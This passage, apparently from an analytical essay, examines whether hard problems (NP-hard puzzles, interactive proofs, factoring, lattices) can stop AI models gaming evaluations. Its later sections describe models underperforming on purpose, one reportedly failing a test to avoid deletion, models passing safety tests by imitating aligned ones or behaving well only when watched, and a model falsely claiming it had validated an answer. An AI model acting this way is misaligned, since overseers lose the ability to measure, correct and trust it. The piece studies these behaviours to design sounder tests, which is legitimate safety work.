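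Removing this clue doesn't guarantee that the puzzle is hard. The tester could use conditions that specify only whether the number of yeses among certain letters is odd or even. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) notes that these conditions hide the solution better than any others it considers, yet Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves the puzzle quickly. Researchers are still working on safer methods. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) gives one for hiding more than two solutions, with theoretical evidence that the puzzles are hard.

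Instead of planting a solution, the tester can generate puzzles at random, run a solver on them and keep those it solves. These puzzles contain no planted clue, but anyone with the same software can solve them too.

### Three generations of benchmarks

An early example is *NPHardEval* (2023), which has 900 questions, a hundred for each of nine tasks, at ten levels of difficulty. Three tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points, have polynomial-time algorithms. Three are NP-complete, meaning they are NP-hard but a computer can check a solution quickly. The last three are NP-hard without that guarantee, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A tester can quickly add up the length of a proposed route, but may have to solve the problem to know that no shorter one exists.

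*NPHardEval* planned to replace its questions every month so that models couldn't fit them too closely. It also trained three small open models on five earlier versions to test whether this would let a model "hack" the next one.

In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only NP-complete problems, 25 in total, so that every solution would be easy to check. Their program can generate any number of puzzles, each with at least one solution. The model has to produce a solution because it could answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. The researchers claim that the unlimited supply prevents memorisation and that testers can keep raising the difficulty as models improve.

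They tested ten models on twelve of the problems, with 90 puzzles at each of ten difficulty levels. On 3-SAT, nearly all the models accessed online solved at least 80% of the puzzles at the easiest level and almost none at the hardest, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 15% or less. Accuracy fell similarly on most of the other problems. An exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still solved more than half of the hardest puzzles about finding a short string that contains a given set of shorter ones.

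However, Yang and colleagues calibrated the levels on language models, so that level 1 means over 90% success and level 10 under 10%. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzles are for other methods. For example, DeepSeek-R1 failed on a network of just 40 points, a size that ordinary solvers handle easily. The models had no tools, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

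*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help models solve puzzles. Its 329 puzzles cover 39 types, from placing queens on a chessboard to scheduling golfers. A solver determined in advance whether each puzzle has a solution. About 31% have none, and for these the model has to say so. Twelve models answered both unaided and with the option to run Python programs, with solvers available, up to eight times per puzzle. The table shows six of the models.

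| Model | Right about whether a solution exists, no tools | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 72.0% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.9% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

A program that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%, well above Claude 4.6 Sonnet without tools. That model was usually right about whether a solution existed but rarely produced one that passed the check. Pati and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning. Newer models have replaced most of the models in the table, so the ranking is dated. The gap between the last two columns is more relevant to gaming than the ranking is.

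### Memorised answers, bluffs and borrowed solvers

Fresh puzzles stop a model from reciting answers. A 3-SAT puzzle with only 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible true/false assignments, and the tester can use each puzzle only once.

The check also keeps bluffs from working. Yang and colleagues print some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a hard string puzzle. The model settled on a string that it suspected was missing some of the required parts, and called this an "educated guess". Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrongly claimed that it had validated its result. A human grader might have believed that claim, but a checking program tests only the answer.

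A less careful design may resist memorisation only while the model doesn't know how the test works. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) take multiple-choice questions and ask which of several compound statements are true, such as "I or II is correct" and "III is not correct". This cut accuracy from 90% to 43% on one well-known set of questions. They argue that a model that has memorised the original answer can do no better than guess if it doesn't know the rules for building the new questions. But a model that knows those rules and remembers that the answer was II can mark both example statements true without reading the question.

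NP-hard puzzles don't rely on that kind of ignorance, but a model can still practice them. *Forge* (2026) turns generators of NP-hard problems into training environments that reward a model for better solutions. A model trained this way may really be good at the puzzles in a test. The tester goes wrong only by treating the score as a measure of general reasoning.

The greatest weakness is that a model can use a solver to do the puzzle. Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because a model that can run code could solve an easier problem by programming the known algorithm. They considered NP-complete problems intractable "even with specialized tools". That is true of the worst cases as puzzles grow, but at the sizes in *MathConstraint*, access to solvers raised the twelve models' average score from 39% to 59%. Scores also depend heavily on how many program runs the tester allows,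 and cutting the number from eight to four lowered them by up to 37 points.

The tester can make puzzles harder for solvers, but then has to measure hardness directly. Singla and Pareek (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, trained two language models to write optimisation problems and rewarded them when a solver had to search through many cases. But what is hard for a solver may not be hard for a language model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compares two families of puzzles with nearly the same density of conditions. In the largest puzzles, a standard solver hits at least ten times as many dead ends in one family as in the other. With a limit of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), a reasoning model wrote more on the family that was easier for the solver. With a limit of 32,000, there was no clear difference.

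New theory has so far changed little at these sizes. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a long-standing conjecture that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially. OpenAI published a similar result at about the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and conditions.

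### Catching a false sum

A model that says a puzzle has no solution has nothing to show the checker. Pati and colleagues could grade such answers only because their solver had already determined whether each puzzle had a solution. Interactive proofs can do better because the tester can question the model about its claim.

A central tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a weak tester check a sum with far too many terms for it to add up. The sum can count a puzzle's solutions, so a total of zero proves that there are none. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the protocol, and it led to the proof system behind the interactive-proof test for forecasters.

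Take a puzzle with a single condition, "*x* is yes or *y* is yes", and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula

*F*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Adding its values for the four possible sets of answers gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so there are three solutions. Suppose a model claims that there are four. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

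1. The tester asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the model needs a line whose values add up to 4, and sends 2*x* + 1.
2. The tester confirms that 1 + 3 = 4, and picks a random number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 5. The model's line gives 11 there, so the model now has to defend the claim that *F*(5, 0) + *F*(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
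3. The tester asks for *F*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 5 − 4*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The model needs 11, and sends 5 + *y*.
4. The tester confirms that 5 + 6 = 11, and picks a random number for *y*, say 7. The model's line gives 12. The tester works out *F*(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. Since 12 isn't 78, the tester rejects the claim.

Each false claim forces the model to make another about a smaller sum, until the tester can check one value directly. The model avoids detection only if a random number falls where its false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so whatever false lines the model chooses, the chance is at most 1/101 in each round and 2/101, or about 2%, in total.

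*Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the tester's chance of accepting a false claim is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the number of values each random number can take. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the tester needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. If no variable has a power above 50 and the tester works modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the tester accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻²⁶.

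To send the true formulas, an honest model has to compute sums over an enormous number of terms, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for puzzles of this kind. An honest model may therefore be unable to pass, even though the tester will almost certainly catch a false answer. Later researchers designed "doubly efficient" proofs for problems that an honest prover can solve in polynomial time, so that proving the answer takes only moderately more work than finding it.

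### Proofs and arguments

The sum-check, like Arthur's test of Merlin, is sound however much computing power the prover has. Computer scientists reserve the word "proof" for protocols with this property. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, uses the term "argument" for a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

A single protocol can combine both kinds of protection. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove to an auditor how it trained a language model without revealing the model. The developer first commits to its data by publishing a short code that fixes the data without showing it. The auditor then tests the training calculations with sum-checks and similar methods. Those tests are sound against anyone, but the commitment relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. A developer who could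 solve it could open the same commitment in two ways, so the whole protocol is only an argument.

Arguments are popular because they require little computation to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives both arguments and proofs for checking an AI model's work. In its most efficient argument, the tester's running time hardly depends on the size of the calculation, while in its proofs it grows with the calculation. But an argument is a risky choice against a model that is getting better at breaking cryptography.

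*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid much of this trade-off when the tester controls the computer on which the model runs. Suppose the model claims to have written out a long calculation, and the tester asks to see a few lines. A dishonest model could invent each line to fit the ones it has already shown. The tester can prevent this by saving the model's state before asking for any line and restoring that state before each new request. The model then has no memory of the other requests, so it can't adjust a line to fit the ones it has already shown.

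The result is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power, and it uses no cryptography. In one experiment, the calculation called a small image classifier up to 67 million times, but the tester had to call it only about 76 times to check the calculation. The protection fails if the model can store information somewhere that the tester doesn't reset.

### Models that prove their answers

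A language model doesn't automatically know how to take part in such a proof. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small models to do so for a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof consists of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and add the numbers −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

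The tester checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. No prover can pass these checks with a wrong answer, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6. This means there can't be a larger common divisor.

The researchers used a model with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

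| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for proofs the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A tester who accepted only proven answers from the second model would have rejected correct answers for 38.5% of the pairs. This is a failure of completeness if the test is meant to measure whether the model knows the answer. Showing the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding these numbers, nearly removed the problem. The models also succeeded on some pairs that needed more steps than the training examples had shown.

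For harder tasks, Amit and colleagues suggest making training examples backwards, by choosing a proof first and then writing a question to fit it. They acknowledge that a model may then learn patterns in how the questions were made instead of a general method. Planted puzzles carry the same risk, because most of the requirements may point to the answer.

Rewarding answers that a program accepts has since become a standard way to train large language models, usually called "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". Most of this training checks only final answers and doesn't involve interactive proofs.

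Other successors replace the fixed checking program with a trained one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This extends the method to questions for which nobody can write a checker, but the guarantee holds against every prover only if someone can show that the trained checker is sound. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses ordinary language models as both prover and checker, and acknowledges that the checker may accept wrong arguments and reject correct ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies what guarantees remain when a fallible person does the checking.

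### What a pass measures

A model can't fake the ability to solve 3-SAT puzzles, because a model that reliably produces correct solutions to new puzzles has that ability. Using an outside solver counts as cheating only if the tester wants to know what the model can do unaided. In that case, the tester has to cut off access to solvers, because the tester can't tell from a solution where it came from.

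The protection comes mainly from the new questions and the reliable check. Long multiplications with new numbers are easy for a computer but would be just as difficult to fake. Hardness lets the tester keep the test challenging as models improve, but it doesn't distinguish honest models from dishonest ones. In the identity check with two primes, the person who passed honestly had a secret that made the problem easy. In a puzzle test, neither kind of model has such a secret, so both fail if the puzzle is too hard to solve.

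A pass is also much more informative than a fail. A correct solution proves that the model could find one with whatever help it had, but a wrong answer may come from a model that could have solved the puzzle and chose not to.

Few of the properties that testers care about can be turned into problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. Such problems need an exact definition of success, as in factoring a number, drawing up a timetable or writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Chen and colleagues give the contrasting example of a long legal contract. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgement, but classical interactive proofs need a mathematical description of the calculation they check. No efficient proof system can cover every calculation that relies on outside judgements, because a result might depend on every judgement being correct.

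Chen and colleagues, and later Guan and colleagues, therefore consider only results that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. Suppose a model's verdict on a contract combines thousands of judgements about individual passages, and changing 5% of them would never change the verdict. The model then has to misreport more than 5% of the judgements to defend a false verdict. If the tester asks a lawyer about 60 random passages, the chance of catching at least one misreported judgement is over 95%.

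This shows only that the verdict follows from what the lawyer would say about each passage. If the lawyer would overlook a harmful clause, the model can overlook it too and still pass. Testers also have no agreed list of judgements from which to derive a verdict about a model's values or intentions.

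## Do the hardness assumptions hold against today's strongest models?

Hard problems protect a tester only while the agent taking the test can't solve them. Theorists judged most of these problems hard when the only attackers were people and the programs people wrote. In 2026, AI models found several new attacks. Some break keys of a certain size but not longer ones. Others break a single cryptographic scheme, or a general assumption that many schemes depend on.

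### Neural networks that learn to vote strategically

Computational hardness gave elections little protection even before these advances, because simple programs can manipulate most elections that can be manipulated at all. However, those programs usually need to know all the other ballots. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) tested how well small neural networks could learn to vote strategically from the kind of information an opinion poll provides.

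They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes on eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's ratings of the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many first choices each candidate had or who would win each head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking to submit, out of 720 possible when there were six candidates.

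A ballot's score was the voter's gain over voting sincerely, divided by the gap between their highest and lowest ratings. Suppose a voter rates three candidates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A false ballot that elects the second candidate instead of the third scores (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63.

The researchers generated elections in three ways. In two of them, voters' ratings were random or their rankings varied around a common order. Large enough networks then learned to profit under all eight rules, knowing only who would win each head-to-head contest. In the third, voters preferred candidates who were close to them on a two-dimensional map. Even the best networks couldn't profit there under three of the rules:

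- maximin;
- Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score;
- Split Cycle, which handles circular majorities by ignoring the narrowest win in each circle.

Maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. The table compares the networks' success with the complexity results for a single manipulator.

| Rule | Finding a manipulation with full information | What the networks learned |
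|---|---|---|
| Borda | Polynomial time | Large gains, with relatively small networks |
| Maximin | Polynomial time | Small gains at most |
| STV | NP-hard | Small gains |
| Nanson | NP-hard | Some gains, except in the map elections |

NP-hardness poorly predicts which voting rules resisted manipulation by the networks. Bartholdi and colleagues' greedy algorithm can manipulate any maximin election that a single voter could manipulate, but it needs the other voters' ballots, which the networks didn't have. A manipulator who knew every ballot would have gained more under STV than under maximin, but with most kinds of information the networks gained little under STV. When they knew only who would win if everyone voted sincerely, they achieved 30% to 40% of the possible gain under STV and almost nothing under maximin or Split Cycle.

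We can't tell from these figures how a much stronger agent would do. Holliday and colleagues compared the networks with an ideal manipulator who knows everything, so a shortfall may come from missing information or from a lack of skill. An agent with more computing power could simulate thousands of electorates that match the poll, try all 720 rankings in each, and submit the one that does best on average. That would make up for a lack of skill but not for missing information. Organisers of small elections therefore probably gain more by keeping ballots secret than by adopting an NP-hard rule.

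The experiments also stop at six candidates, because each network has to output a probability for every possible ranking. NP-hardness matters only in elections with many more candidates.

### Language models as voters

A language model can read the rules of an election and reason about them without special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well models do this. The model is given its preferences, the voting rule, the tie-breaking rule and the ballots of four other voters, and then casts the fifth ballot. Depending on the prompt, it is told to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

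The benchmark has 600 elections with three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, STV and a version of Copeland's rule. In exactly half of them, the model could gain by voting insincerely. A program tries every possible ballot, at most 120 per election, so before any model answers, the researchers know every insincere ballot that would benefit it.

They published these exact results and some simple baselines, but no scores for language models. A voter who picks a ballot at random finds a lie that helps them in 22% of the elections where one exists. In elections this small, random guessing works best under STV, the NP-hard rule, at 30%, and worst under Borda, at 13%. A random voter also casts an insincere ballot in 93% of the elections where lying can't help, so the benchmark counts pointless lies separately.

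A model that can run code could copy the program and find the best ballot every time. The benchmark can measure whether models will vote strategically and how well they do it without tools, but its elections are far too small for computational hardness to prevent strategic voting.

### The factoring records of 2026

Factoring is a stronger barrier because a tester can choose the numbers. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a factoring challenge, a list of numbers that are each the product of two secret primes. The largest one factored so far is a rough measure of what attackers can do. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring the 250-digit number took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, with the work spread over tens of thousands of machines.

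On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260, a number with 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). It isn't clear how much AI contributed. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used none, but a later article in Slovak by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents. Lu can't have found the factor by testing primes at random, as Scientific American guessed, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits.

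AI's role in the next record is clearer. Weis (2026) states in *RSA-896* that he factored this 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. He published both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check them with one multiplication. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were working at once.

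*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, attributes them to "faster engineering, not a math break". The engineering gain was large. By the usual formula, factoring RSA-896 takes about 6.7 times as much work as factoring RSA-250, or 18,000 core-years on the processors used for the 2020 record. Each of Weis's GPUs therefore did the work of about 600 of those cores.

### How large a number should a tester choose?

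The number field sieve is the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. Like the trick for 8051, it looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number *N*. If we drop the lower-order terms, its running time grows in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(*x*) means *e*ˣ. We can use this to compare a 2048-bit number with RSA-896:

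1. For an 896-bit number, ln *N* is about 621 and ln ln *N* is about 6.43. The expression in brackets is 56.7.
2. For a 2048-bit number, ln *N* is about 1,420 and ln ln *N* is about 7.26. The expression in brackets is 81.0.
3. The difference is 24.3, so the larger number takes about *e*²⁴·³ times as much work, or roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times.

The table extends the calculation to other sizes and assumes the same efficiency as in the RSA-896 record.

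| Size in bits | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 3,072 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures are rough because the formula ignores memory and the terms we dropped, but they show that a 1024-bit number is a poor choice for a test. Somebody with the 1,100 GPUs used for the RSA-896 record could factor one in about ten months. A 2048-bit number would take a million years to factor with a million GPUs.

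A tester can offset attackers' better engineering by using longer numbers. If attackers became a thousand times faster, adding about 440 bits to a 2,048-bit number would restore the original safety margin. In an identity check with two secret primes, the extra bits would add almost no work for an honest participant. In Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test for forecasters, where each bit takes a day of weather to reveal, they would add almost two and a half years.

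A better algorithm could do far more damage. If someone found a method with the same running-time formula but exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, factoring a 2048-bit number would take about a hundredth of the work that RSA-896 takes now, or four months on a single GPU. The tester would need about 7,300 bits to restore the margin, and the factoring test would last forty years. If the new method ran in polynomial time, as a known method for large quantum computers does, longer numbers would give little protection because the gamer's work would grow at a rate not very different from the tester's.

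Testers have one advantage over people who encrypt secrets, because most tests have a deadline and an attack discovered after it can't change the answers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns, in a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a message may have to resist attacks that nobody will discover for decades. A tester can choose a problem size that is safe against current attacks by a generous margin, and use a different problem next time.

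### Attacks on particular schemes

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

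Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the number of bits therefore reduces the work to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that the same model recovered the full key of HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened test version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The model also devised a theoretical attack that is 200 to 800 times faster than previous ones on a version of the AES-128 cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither result threatens systems in use, but they show that a model can find structure in a scheme that human reviewers had missed.

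In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older key size. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Bulk factoring would matter to a tester who sets thousands of factoring problems of the same size, because anyone gaming the test may be able to share work across the problems.

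### When a general assumption fails

Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's refutation of the hypothesis, and Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has verified it. The algorithm in the refutation also counts a puzzle's solutions, which is harder than finding one.

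OpenAI's algorithm saves no time on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. But as Szeider points out, every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis has lost its premise. The algorithm doesn't provide a fast way to count groups of mutual acquaintances, but it removes a standard reason for thinking that counting them is slow. Dwork and colleagues relied on that slowness to show how much work query access can require of a predictor.

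In November, Anthropic shared results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the results in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component.

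Ignoring constants, this grows as *n*^(log₂ *n*), much more slowly than 2ⁿ. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the first rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, and the second from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². A tester who relied on larger components would therefore get much less extra safety than expected.

The constants make the attack useless for now. Even against the smallest keys in the current US standards, it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components, while *n* stays at 256.

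The most serious news for testers came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet. Better software can't repair such flaws. The companies named no schemes and withheld their methods, but they said the findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Tsai quotes a post in which Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

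| Result in 2026 | What it broke | What it left standing |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 and RSA-896 | Two numbers, both much smaller than those in common use | The assumption that factoring is hard |
| HAWK | One signature scheme | The current lattice standards |
| Google DeepMind's two weaknesses | RSA with 1024-bit keys | RSA with longer keys |
| Algorithms for 3-SAT | A general assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis | P ≠ NP, and the difficulty of puzzles of practical size |
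| Quantum attack on structured lattices | A general assumption about how fast their security grows | The key sizes in the standards |
| Weaknesses disclosed on 5 December | Undisclosed mathematics behind some cryptography in use | The US post-quantum standards |

The estimates for 2048-bit numbers assume the best public method. If the undisclosed weaknesses make factoring easier, those estimates could be far too high, and an outside tester cannot correct them. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which are the models that need evaluating before release. A model taking a test based on factoring might therefore be able to use a better attack than any the tester knows.

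The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* for proving how a developer trained a model may also be vulnerable. It relies on the discrete logarithm problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography is based on a form of that problem.

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken one. A tester can do the same. If an identity check requires two secrets, one protected by factoring and the other by an unstructured lattice, an impostor has to break both.

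### Lower bounds and limited ingenuity

No one has settled whether P = NP. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle it either. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps on an input of *n* letters is much faster than an exponential-time algorithm but still slower than any polynomial-time one. It would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of 10,000 letters.

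Hu and Shmaya's theorem covers all computable forecasters, including any language model running on an ordinary computer. It is also unaffected, because it needs no unproved assumption. The diagonal test and the sum-check protocol need none either.

The diagonal test relies on a proven lower bound on the computation that any program needs for some task. A cleverer model can't get around such a bound. It can only use more computing power than the tester assumed, and the tester can allow for this by making the test harder. If forecasters can now take *n*⁴ steps instead of *n*², the tester can move from a test that takes *n*³ steps to one that takes *n*⁵. If a task provably takes 2ⁿ steps, adding ten to *n* offsets a thousandfold increase in the agent's computing power.

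If a barrier holds only because nobody has found a shortcut, a single idea can remove it at every problem size, and the tester may get no warning. The usual evidence for such a barrier is a long record of failed attacks, but that record reflects the abilities of the people who tried. HAWK's two years of expert review were reassuring when a serious attack took a specialist months, but much less so once a model could find one in 60 hours. Factoring has resisted attacks for the nearly fifty years since RSA was invented, which is far better evidence, but humans made nearly all of those attacks.

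Barriers that depend on the agent missing something simple are likely to fail soonest. For example, a model can defeat one of Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires by being slightly more observant than the tester expected, without making any mathematical discovery. The same is true of an unusual forecasting test that seems safe because nobody has published a strategy for passing it.

AI research can also strengthen hardness assumptions. CIRG notes that Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results put those schemes on a firmer theoretical footing. The panel urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Testers would then have a record of failed attacks by models, which is the evidence they need when the test-taker is a model. Models can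 also prove that problems are hard. Eisele mentions a November proof by a research version of Claude that separates two classes in algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation requires.

For a simple identity check, a tester can avoid hardness assumptions by giving the honest passer a random 100-digit password and keeping a copy. An impostor has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of guessing it, however much computing power it has. But somebody might steal the tester's copy, whereas a tester who uses the product of two primes has no secret to lose.

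## Which ways of gaming an AI evaluation does hardness leave open?

A hard problem can stop an agent from finding the right answer. It can't stop an agent from giving a wrong answer on purpose, behaving well only during tests, or going after its score directly. For hidden abilities and hidden aims, the argument has three premises:

1. A hard problem separates two agents only if one can solve it and the other can't, because one has more computing power or knows something useful, such as a pair of secret primes.
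2. An agent that can solve a problem can also answer it wrongly, and a wrong answer costs nothing to produce.
3. Two models can have the same computing power and the same knowledge but different aims.

A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, which is what testers hope to learn when they ask whether it could help build a weapon.

A model can also game a test of its aims by imitating a model that has the intended ones. Suppose model A has the aims its developer intended and passes a test of safe behaviour 99 times in 100. Model B is equally capable but has different aims. If B can work out what A would answer, it can pass just as often by giving the same answers, so the test has completeness but no soundness. The ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's proof also imitates an honest expert, but imitation is easier for B because the purpose of a safety test is usually easy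 to guess. A tester could tell the two apart by giving A a secret that makes some hard problem easy, but would first have to know which model had the intended aims.

B can need very little computation beyond what A needs, even though it must work out A's answers as well as pursue its own plans. A tester who allows only enough time for an honest answer might therefore fail to stop it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast replication, so they measured its rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. They did no strategic reasoning, and a model could similarly follow a fixed rule of behaving well unless it is clearly in real use.

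A tester can also look inside the models, because A and B must differ internally even if their answers match. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that such an inspection may well be harder to fool than a standard benchmark, but it relies on understanding the model's internal workings, not on computational hardness. A model could even use a hard problem to hide its behaviour from testers.

### Can testers make deliberate failure costly?

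The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Harder questions wouldn't have prevented this, because the model had already solved the ones it was given.

Clumsy sandbagging leaves evidence. On 100 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random gets about 25 right, and would get five or fewer right only about once in eight million attempts. A score of five therefore suggests that the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful model can aim for 25, or copy the mistakes of a weaker model.

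The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten detection methods in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that examined the models' internal workings looked more promising at first, but the first team found ways to defeat them too.

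Training the models on the task worked better. A single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance. Training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a decision about release, because the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do.

Rewarding correct answers during training similarly makes sandbagging harder to sustain, because training strengthens whatever produced each correct answer. But this only works if the tester can recognise a correct answer and the model sometimes gives one. If the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts provide about five successes to reinforce, but more attempts don't help if it never answers correctly.

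A tester could instead promise the model something it wants, such as release, in return for a high score. That might work for a test of mathematics, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities has to lead to restrictions, or there would be little point in running the test. Cryptography can't remove this conflict. It could prove that an answer came from the model under test, but the proof would also hold for a deliberately wrong answer, because the decision to answer wrongly is part of the same calculation.

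### What would an undetectable test require?

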